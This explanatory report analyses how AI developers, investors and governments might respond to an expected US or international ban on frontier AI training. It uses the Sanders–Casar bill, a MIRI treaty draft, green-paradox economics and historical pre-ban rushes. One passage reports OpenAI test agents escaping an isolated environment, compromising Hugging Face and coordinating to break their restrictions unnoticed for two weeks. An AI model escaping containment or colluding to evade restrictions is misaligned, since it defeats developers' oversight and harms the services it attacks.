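# How governments, AI developers and others are likely to respond to an expected ban on frontier AI development

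## What an AI moratorium would prohibit, and how close one is

An AI moratorium, or ban, is a legally binding halt on developing artificial intelligence above a stated level. It may be temporary or permanent. A company's own promise to stop is a voluntary pause, which it can end when it likes. No country has a general ban on advanced AI in force, but two members of the United States Congress have introduced one, and a group of researchers has drafted an international treaty that would impose one. Any such ban would take time to pass and enforce, so the companies and governments it binds would know about it in advance. They might hurry their work, lobby, buy chips, move abroad or hide what they are doing. Changes that people make because they expect a rule that does not yet apply are called announcement effects. The size of the effect would depend a good deal on what the ban would forbid and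 how likely people think it is.

### Why most proposals limit training

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model consists mainly of its weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well at predicting text or completing tasks. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The difference matters for a ban because weights are a large file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A law against new training would not remove existing copies.

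Compute is the computing power that both activities use. Developers measure training compute in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The totals are so large that developers write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies.

Most drafters choose such a threshold because chips are easier to trace than ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and governments can trace these because few firms are involved in supplying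 them. A developer can also calculate before training whether a run will cross the threshold, while it is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do.

A compute limit restricts capability only indirectly. Methods improve, so a training run of a given size yields a better model each year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that models at their own proposed limit would be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement took effect. Nobody knows at what scale the danger starts, and existing proposals set different limits. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set the threshold at 10^26 operations in S. 2938, a bill that would create a federal testing programme and, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket, fine violators at least $1 million a day. Other proposals would restrict what training depends on rather than training itself. In March,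 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, goes much further. It would permanently ban one category of system and temporarily pause a wider one. Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

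The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system meets the bill's definition if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions.

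That list may cover more than the bill's name suggests. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits that the bill would ban. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the law would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot and would mostly affect the next generation. Much would depend on how regulators read words like "deceive". If Reason is right, AI companies could lose products they sell now as well as ones they are planning, which would give them more reason to fight the bill.

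The pause covers "advanced" systems, generally those whose training used at least 10^25 computing operations, and the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure each year. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning (further training a finished model) a covered system, and from deploying one they had not yet released. Models already on the market could apparently stay there unchanged. On a plain reading, a company could not even retrain such a model to repair a safety fault, though regulators might well find a way round that.

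The law's pause would start at once, Stan reports, and would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It has no fixed end date, so a Congress that disliked AI could prolong it by declining to fund the department, and an administration could prolong it by hiring slowly. Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter and would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before public release.

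Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Abroad, the bill relies on diplomacy and export controls. The new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not they were reached.

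### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's researchers argue that a halt in one country would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Their November 2025 draft therefore puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition, with a joint executive council. It aims to bring in every other state by offering benefits such as access to AI infrastructure or, failing that, by imposing sanctions. The researchers expect that the halt might have to last for decades. Their draft works out in detail a demand that tens of thousands of people had signed the month before, in the Statement on Superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, the signatories wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public is strongly in favour.

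The draft MIRI agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Repeating either run would breach the MIRI agreement but would fall outside the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

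To check compliance, the coalition would find the world's AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside those facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most around 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At that lower speed, a training run on 16 of them would pass the lower threshold in roughly two weeks but would need roughly four years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small cluster could therefore sometimes evade the approval requirement, but a frontier-sized run would be too slow to be practical.

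Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Their first job would be to distinguish training from inference, since the draft agreement lets people keep using existing AI. The draft also restricts research, because with compute capped, better algorithms would become the main remaining way to make models more capable. The coalition would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or that would defeat the monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist at present.

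### What people know as a ban approaches

The transition period runs from when a ban becomes probable to when it is both in force and enforced. It has three stages, which differ mainly in what each party knows. No general AI ban has yet gone through these stages, so this description is based on the two proposals and on how laws usually come about.

While a ban is only probable, developers know which training runs they have under way, how many chips they have on order and how soon their next model will be ready. They do not know the ban's threshold, definitions or date, all of which can change quickly. In early September, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Three weeks later, their announcement of the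 finished bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that "exceeds" humans across most domains. A developer who had planned around the first definition would have prepared for a different law. Legislators write the terms but learn about work inside the companies largely from what the companies disclose. Foreign governments can read the draft but must guess whether it will pass. Chip makers see the orders, so they may notice stockpiling before any official does.

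Once a ban is adopted, its text is fixed, so a developer can work out whether a planned training run is illegal and what the punishment would be. The developer cannot work out the odds of getting caught, because the inspectors may not exist yet. The enforcing government does not know where all the chips are. Under the MIRI draft, police and intelligence agencies would have to find them by combining supply records, power consumption, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. A rival state can see that the law has passed but cannot yet tell whether anyone is obeying it.

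Once a ban is enforced, much of this uncertainty goes away. The authorities have a register of chips, companies have seen how the first inspections and prosecutions turned out, and other states can check some of the results. Still, nobody can rule out a surviving covert project.

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start as soon as the bill was adopted, so companies' only warning would come earlier, while the bill's fate was still in doubt. The pause would last only until the new department had its staff and rules, so the agency responsible for supervising advanced AI would be incomplete throughout the pause. Catching violators would presumably fall to existing prosecutors without much technical help.

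### How likely a ban looks

A year ago a bill like this would have had almost no audience in Congress. That changed largely because of a break-in by AI models. In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other public services. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 of these agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the restrictions on them, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

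Sanders and Casar gave this as a reason for their bill, along with incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Meta's model had internet access because somebody had misconfigured the test, which is alarming but not really an escape. Members of both parties responded to the incidents with bills, most of them milder than Sanders and Casar's. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes several, including the bipartisan Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September the heads of the leading AI companies also called for a slower pace of development.

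President Donald Trump has taken the opposite position, calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, which is one of the main things the Sanders–Casar bill would require. The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes one, a process for developers to share models with the government before release.

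When the bill appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The November midterms removed part of that obstacle. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda on "day 1". The AI questions on local ballots concerned data centres, and the voters who passed about 33 restrictive measures were worried mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the election result should not be read as a vote for a pause or a ban.

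Both bills were still in committee in November. If they do not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A new version would need a majority that includes cautious Democrats, and then either the president's signature or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Support is thin even among people who want strict rules. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, have endorsed the bill in their own names.

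All this makes a binding American ban unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind, possibly because of a worse incident. A ban like the one MIRI proposes looks further off, because China would have to agree to it as well as the United States. Strictly speaking, the transition period has not begun. But a company with billions of dollars invested in unfinished models may start preparing for a ban even if it thinks one is unlikely.

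## Why expecting a ban changes the timing of AI work

Expecting a ban can speed up some AI work and discourage other work, depending largely on how long the work takes. A developer has reason to release a model before the ban, because it may be able to go on selling that model afterwards but may have nothing to sell if it is still training when the ban arrives. A new data centre becomes a worse investment, because the ban might come long before the building has paid for itself. Economists met this problem earlier in climate policy, where some feared that a promise to limit fossil fuels would make their owners sell them faster.

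### The green paradox

*Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) starts with an oil owner who can sell a barrel today or leave it in the ground. Money from a sale earns interest, while a barrel left in the ground may sell for more later. Ignoring the cost of pumping, waiting pays only if the oil price rises by at least the interest rate. At 5% interest, a barrel worth $100 today would have to sell for at least $105 next year.

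Now suppose the owner might lose the oil. In Sinn's example, a sheikh fears a revolt and has the same small probability π of losing his oil in each period. The chance that he still owns it after t periods is exp(−πt), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. He will wait to sell only if he expects the price to rise at least as fast as the interest rate plus π. If π is 3% a year, next year's price has to be about $108, and if he expects less, he does better to pump now. Other owners with the same fear make the same calculation, so more oil reaches the market today and less remains for later, until the price is rising steeply enough that the remaining owners are willing to wait.

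*The Green Paradox* (Sinn, 2015) applies the same reasoning to environmental policy instead of a revolt. A resource owner who expects to lose the market has a reason to sell early, whoever is responsible for the loss. The paradox is that a climate policy that tightens gradually could therefore raise emissions in the meantime. If the policy's cut to the price producers receive grows over time in present value, owners extract sooner. If the cut stays constant, they don't change their timing, and if it shrinks, they wait.

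The evidence for this effect is weaker than the argument for it. Sinn believes that fear of green policy helps explain why oil in April 2015 cost about as much, after inflation, as it had just before the price jump of 1979. But many other things affect oil prices, and Sinn acknowledges that there had been very little empirical research. Sinn also reports a study by Bohn and Deacon, which found that political risk can slow oil extraction by making companies less willing to explore and buy equipment, but that frequent coups and constitutional changes speed it up. Better evidence on rushing comes from bans in other fields, where researchers could measure what people did beforehand.

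### How well the comparison fits AI

Like the sheikh, an AI developer would lose something to a ban that it could otherwise do later. Delaying a training run by a year often makes sense because chips get cheaper and methods improve, but it makes much less sense if the run might be illegal by then. The developer also bears only part of the harm if haste leads to an accident, just as the oil owner bears only a small part of the damage from climate change.

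The comparison with oil is weaker on the production side. Sinn's argument relies on oil already existing and usually costing little to extract relative to its value. He contrasts oil with cars, which somebody has to make, and a frontier model is more like a car. Somebody has to build the data centre, buy the chips and hire the researchers, and the fear of a ban makes these investments less attractive. The effect that Bohn and Deacon found in oil exploration should therefore matter a good deal more in AI.

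A half-finished model is also worth much less than half the value of a finished one. An oil owner who is halfway through extraction when a ban begins has at least sold half the oil, but a developer halfway through building a model may have spent billions on something it can neither complete nor sell. A developer with no hope of finishing before the ban therefore has little reason to hurry.

Rushing also has a more lasting effect in AI than in oil. An oil rush mainly changes when emissions happen, because oil burnt this year cannot be burnt next year. AI research is not used up, and anyone who later learns of a method discovered in a rush can use it. A rush could therefore leave the world with more capable AI both when the ban begins and when it ends.

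### What hurrying is worth

Suppose a project is worth $10 billion if the developer finishes it before a ban and nothing otherwise. If the ban has a constant monthly probability h of arriving, a project that takes T months has a chance of about exp(−hT) of being finished in time. With h = 3%, that chance is about 70% for a 12-month project and 79% if the developer can finish in 8 months. Hurrying therefore adds 9 percentage points, which is worth about $0.9 billion. It is worthwhile if the extra chips, overtime and mistakes cost less than that.

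The dollar amounts are invented, but the way the gain from hurrying changes with h is informative. The gain equals $10 billion × [exp(−8h) − exp(−12h)]. It is zero when there is no risk of a ban, and it rises with h to a peak of about $1.5 billion when exp(4h) equals 1.5, or h is about 10% a month. Beyond that point the gain falls, because the ban will probably arrive before even the hurried project is complete. At 30% a month, the 8-month version has only a 9% chance of finishing before a ban, and the gain is about $0.6 billion.

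The result is different for shorter projects. If a developer could cut a three-month project to two months, the gain would keep rising until h reached about 41% a month. The model therefore implies that as a ban gets closer, developers should give up on new frontier training and speed up projects that are nearly finished.

The gain from hurrying depends heavily on how the ban treats finished products. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill apparently spares models already on sale, so a developer would have to release its model before the ban as well as train it. If the ban stopped sales too, and the product would have earned its $10 billion evenly over two years, the gain at h = 3% would fall from $0.9 billion to about $0.6 billion. It would be about $0.4 billion if the ban were only a pause, after which an unfinished project still had half its value.

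The example's least realistic assumption is that the probability of a ban is constant. Bans depend on elections and votes, so the risk is concentrated around a few dates. A developer that knew a ban would start in ten months would gain the full $10 billion by finishing in eight, but would gain nothing by finishing then if the ban were to start in six.

### Why long investments suffer

A data centre takes years to recover its cost. Suppose one would earn revenue evenly over five years unless a ban ended it. If h is the monthly hazard rate of a ban, the owner can expect to receive a share [1 − exp(−60h)] / (60h) of the planned revenue, which is about 46% at h = 3%. Revenue due at the very end has only a 17% chance of arriving. To break even on average, before interest, the owner would need planned revenue of about $2.16 for every dollar of cost.

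| Monthly probability of a ban | Chance of a ban within a year | Gain from finishing in 8 months, not 12 | Share of data-centre revenue kept if a ban ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5% | $0.15 billion | 89% |
| 1% | 11% | $0.36 billion | 75% |
| 3% | 30% | $0.89 billion | 46% |
| 10% | 70% | $1.48 billion | 17% |
| 20% | 91% | $1.11 billion | 8% |
| 30% | 97% | $0.63 billion | 6% |

These shares assume that the ban shuts the data centre down completely, but most proposals would leave inference legal. If inference provides three quarters of the revenue and continues, the centre keeps about 87% of its expected revenue at h = 3%. It might keep more by using its training chips to serve customers, although every other data centre would be doing the same, which would probably lower prices. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) similarly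 said that existing models could keep serving customers during a pause in new development, and one expected no material slowdown in growth.

Government action can still interrupt inference revenue, however. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic told investors that something similar could happen again.

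Uncertainty can also delay an investment that would be profitable on average. A data centre is hard to resell for another purpose, so an investor who expects Congress to vote in six months may prefer to wait for the result. In 2023, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raised the related objection that, as a proposed six-month halt neared its end, nobody would know whether the government would extend it, and companies would find it very hard to make decisions about hiring, research and products.

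### Commitments and fundraising

Very large sums are at stake. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend about $7.6 trillion on AI computing, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031, according to R&D World. Anthropic alone has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). More than $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and some payments run to 2045.

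Anthropic cannot easily get out of these contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi about the company's prospectus, quotes a report that most of its cloud agreements are noncancelable. One set of contracts, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a ban on training left half of that capacity idle, Anthropic would be paying over $1.5 billion a month for the idle half.

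Commitments like these affect the two decisions differently. Anthropic owes the money whether or not a ban comes, so the payments give it no reason to slow down, and it may as well use the chips for training while training is legal. But it can still decline the next contract, and signing would add payments that a ban could make harder to meet. The prospectus already describes a weaker version of this risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that much of the company's infrastructure cost is fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use, so slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

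For now Anthropic has plenty of money. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the IPO and a private sale together raised about $119.5 billion before expenses. A small part of that went to the founders.

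OpenAI depends more heavily on new money. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts its third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion this autumn but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Fears of overspending on infrastructure seem to have been the main reason. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, also mentions possible new obstacles to building data centres after the midterm elections. A company in this position has a reason to rush out an impressive model before it next raises money. If investors came to expect a ban, they would pay less for the growth expected to follow.

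Share prices give some idea of what worries investors. *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that an index of chip makers fell 5.1% on 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Shares fell further on 5 November, after the midterms. *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (NDTV) reports that Nvidia lost 9.3% that day, its rival AMD 17.3% and CoreWeave, which runs data centres, 9.8%. Two weeks later, Anthropic still sold its shares for more than it had first asked. Investors may therefore be more worried about the companies that supply and house the chips than about the developers, which is roughly what the data-centre example would lead us to expect. But neither fall shows clearly how markets would respond to a probable ban on training, because the first followed calls for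 a voluntary slowdown and the second mostly concerned limits on data centres.

The yield on Anthropic's riskier debt gives a rough ceiling on how likely lenders think a ruinous ban is. Thezvi puts that yield at around 8.5% a year. If all of it compensated lenders for the risk of a ban that left them with nothing, it would imply a risk of about 0.7% a month, or about 1.4% if they expected to recover half their money. Lenders' actual estimates are presumably lower, because part of the yield must pay for ordinary risks. They could still expect a mild ban that let Anthropic go on selling its existing models and paying its debts.

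Construction already under way is continuing. In early November, Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, raised $10 billion by selling shares and borrowed another $10 billion at 7% to 8.5% interest, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. It then announced that it had all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract. One executive told NDTV that capacity under construction should keep AI model upgrades on track through 2028, and that projects planned for later were at greater risk. This forecast fits the model, in which investors finish projects they have paid for but hesitate to start new ones.

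### What holds a rush back

Doubt that a ban will come is probably the main reason developers aren't rushing to finish work before one. A risk of 0.4% a month amounts to roughly a one in ten chance of a ban before President Trump leaves office. At that risk, finishing the $10 billion project four months early is worth only about $150 million, while Anthropic's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to beat one another to market, and fear of a ban probably adds little to them at present.

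A developer that did want to go faster might not be able to. Advanced chips come largely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which cannot expand quickly, and new researchers take months to recruit and train. Extra compute may also save surprisingly little time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when developers devote half their compute to making models more capable, and only 22.1 months when they devote a quarter.

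Run in the other direction, the same formula implies that a developer would need about 3.3 times as much research compute to cut the 18 months to 12, the same proportion as cutting 12 to 8. It could not get that much by reassigning its own chips, because half of them are already doing research. The result follows from Gan's assumptions that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace and that the total supply of compute doubles every six months anyway. Neither assumption is a measurement of a real laboratory, and a single training run may be easier to speed up than a whole research programme. A developer could also save time by testing the finished model less before releasing it, which needs no extra chips and may be the most dangerous way to rush.

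Developers also have to consider that being seen to rush could make a ban more likely. Sanders announced his proposed ban on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. The timing was presumably a coincidence, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) presented the proposal as a response to companies releasing ever more powerful models that they admit they may be unable to control. In the worked example, the benefit of hurrying would disappear if the rush raised the monthly risk of a ban from 3% to 4.5%, because the 8-month project would then have the same 70% chance of success as the 12-month one had before.

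That would be a good reason for a sole developer to hold back, but when there are several, the one that hurries keeps the whole gain from finishing early, while all of them bear the higher risk of a ban. Each may also reasonably suspect that the others will hurry anyway. A developer can limit the political damage by not announcing that it is working faster and not publicizing the new model until it is ready to sell.

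## What people did before earlier bans took effect

Some earlier bans set off a rush before they took effect, while others hardly changed what people did. In 1958 the United States carried out 37 nuclear tests and safety experiments in the seven weeks before it stopped testing. In the early 1990s American power companies had four years' notice of a limit on sulphur pollution, but on the whole they don't seem to have burned extra coal, and they started buying cleaner coal instead. The strength of the evidence also varies. Economists who studied forests and power stations could compare owners who had good reason to fear a new rule with similar owners who had less, but nobody can check how many tests the United States would have carried out in the autumn of 1958 if no halt had been coming.

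### Rushing to meet a known date

President Dwight Eisenhower announced on 22 August 1958 that the United States would suspend nuclear testing for a year from 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did too. That gave the American weapons laboratories ten weeks. The Defense Nuclear Agency's official history, *Operation HARDTACK II*, lists 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, together about three every four days. *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) counts 1,051 American tests from 1945 to the end of 1992, or about 22 a year, so the 19 weapons tests alone nearly matched an average year's total. The United States had run a long series in the Pacific earlier that year, so some of the autumn tests might have happened anyway.

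Testing a weapon is in some ways like releasing a finished AI model. Each is a short final step after years of work, and its results stay useful after a ban. Ten weeks is very little time to design a new weapon, so the laboratories presumably tested devices that were nearly ready. An AI developer with ten weeks' notice could likewise release a model that it had trained but not finished checking.

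Nearly half of the tests in the Nevada series were safety experiments, which check that a weapon will not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosives go off by accident. A rush before a ban can therefore include work that almost everyone would want done. AI developers might likewise make safety repairs sooner if they expected the Sanders–Casar bill to prohibit them later.

A later nuclear agreement is a closer parallel to a compute threshold, because it banned only tests above a certain size. In July 1974 American and Soviet leaders signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. The limit did not start until 31 March 1976, almost 21 months later. A White House document of May 1976, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, explains that the United States had put off ratification until it had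 a second treaty setting the same limit for peaceful explosions. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, neither country ratified for many years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime.

The United States held a series of high-yield nuclear tests in March 1976, the last month before a limit on the size of tests took effect. Officials announced the size of each test only as a range, and during that series they split their range of 200 to 1,000 kilotons into two, above and below 500. Tests this large would be prohibited from April, whereas a 100-kiloton test could wait. The timing looks like a rush, although weapons laboratories may group large tests for other reasons. If AI developers behaved similarly, they would hurry training runs above a ban's threshold and leave smaller ones until later.

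Private traders have also rushed to trade before a ban starts. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) can ban commercial trade in a species. Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007) warned in *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* that last-minute bans of this kind can increase trade. ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade* reports that a CITES ban can take 240 to 420 days to take effect, and that trade tends to rise during that time. The increase was in legal imports, and researchers still needed fieldwork to measure the harm to wild populations. Some traders may have been selling animals they already held.

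The price of a banned product can also rise after the ban. According to the Philippine Star (2007), the price of rhino horn in South Korea rose by 400% in the two years after CITES banned the trade. A trader who expected this would have had a reason to buy before the ban as well as to sell. Similarly, if an AI ban spared models already on sale, their owners would no longer face competition from newer models, so a model released before the ban could earn more than it would have without one.

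### Acting on a rule that might never apply

Unlike the traders and the weapons laboratories, which knew roughly when the rules would change, AI developers currently face a bill that may never pass. Landowners in North Carolina were in a similar position in the 1980s because of the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pine trees. The Endangered Species Act prohibits owners from damaging the habitat of a protected bird that lives on their land, but if the bird has not yet arrived, they may legally cut down the trees that would attract it.

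In a simple model by Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, a landowner gains on average by cutting trees before their best age if this costs less than the expected loss from waiting. The expected loss is the probability that woodpeckers settle on the land and officials find them, multiplied by the income the owner would then lose. Estimates of that lost income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 in timber for one woodpecker colony. If the loss were $100,000 and the probability 10%, the owner would gain on average by cutting early if this cost less than $10,000.

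To test the model, Lueck and Michael examined 1,199 privately owned forest plots that the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners had cut the timber on 385 of them. Owners with more woodpecker colonies nearby were more likely to have cut, even after allowing for the age, type and value of the trees. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated probability rose from 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles to 50.9% with 171 colonies. Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees about 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few.

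Most owners may not have changed their plans. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few made large changes, because the average would fall by three years if only one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70. One landowner, Ben Cone, is known to have switched from cutting at 80 years to cutting at 40. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of mature pine in the southern part of the state's coastal plain, which under ideal conditions would have been enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The lower figures come from counting only colonies within five miles of a plot, and on that measure the effect on cutting was not statistically significant. This may be because some owners close to woodpeckers were already restricted from cutting.

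*Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear whole stands when they did. But Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then officials had drafted rules that halved the land an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995 they also offered owners freedom from further restrictions if they protected an agreed number of birds. Both changes reduced what owners stood to lose, which may be why early cutting faded, though the dates alone cannot establish this.

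The woodpecker could still cause a local rush to cut timber. A blog post, *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*, reports that the small town of Boiling Spring Lakes issued 368 timber-cutting permits in less than a year, largely because landowners feared federal regulation. North Carolina's biggest rush, though, was to drain wetlands. After the state's regulators proposed stricter drainage rules in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. Even if that figure is only roughly right, the effect was much larger than the woodpecker's. Ditches are quick to dig, and the proposed rules would have affected owners whether or not an endangered bird turned up.

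The percentages from forestry do not apply to AI, because acting early is more expensive for AI developers. Southern pine grown purely for timber is ready to cut at 30 to 35 years, so an owner who cut it then instead of letting it grow older lost mainly shade, scenery and hunting, and might even have made more money. An AI developer has to pay for extra chips and staff to finish sooner. The forestry case is still relevant to AI because some owners acted, legally, on a risk that never materialised for many of them.

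Government ownership does not reliably prevent a rush either. Lueck and Michael found that rules protecting endangered species reduced cutting in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, which they attributed to the different incentives of public and private owners. But the weapons laboratories of 1958 hurried their tests even though they worked for the government. A public forester gains little personally from timber sales, while weapons designers and their military customers badly wanted the test results. A government that took over frontier AI development because it wanted the technology for itself would probably behave more like the weapons laboratories.

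Energy companies seem to have reacted to an American climate bill that never became law. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, and the Senate worked on a similar bill that would have capped emissions from 2013. The Senate bill needed at least one Republican vote, but its Republican sponsor, Lindsey Graham, withdrew his support on Saturday 24 April 2010, two days before the planned launch. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2013) treats his withdrawal as an unusually clean test, because even the other sponsors appear not to have expected it. If owners had been selling coal early because they feared the bill, coal prices should have recovered when it collapsed.

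Coal futures, which are contracts for later delivery, did rise in price. In the published version of the study, Lemoine (2017) estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, or roughly 0.2% of annual US emissions. Prices seem to have risen because people stored more coal once the threat of the bill had gone. If so, the bill had until then mainly led them to use up their stocks, which is much easier than opening a mine.

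This result depends on one weekend, and Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, give two reasons to doubt it. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the Gulf of Mexico that same week, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of Graham's departure on fuel prices. They also question when traders learned of the departure. Bettors on a prediction market lowered the bill's chances of passing by five percentage points on the Saturday and five more on the Sunday, then raised them by nearly five on the Monday.

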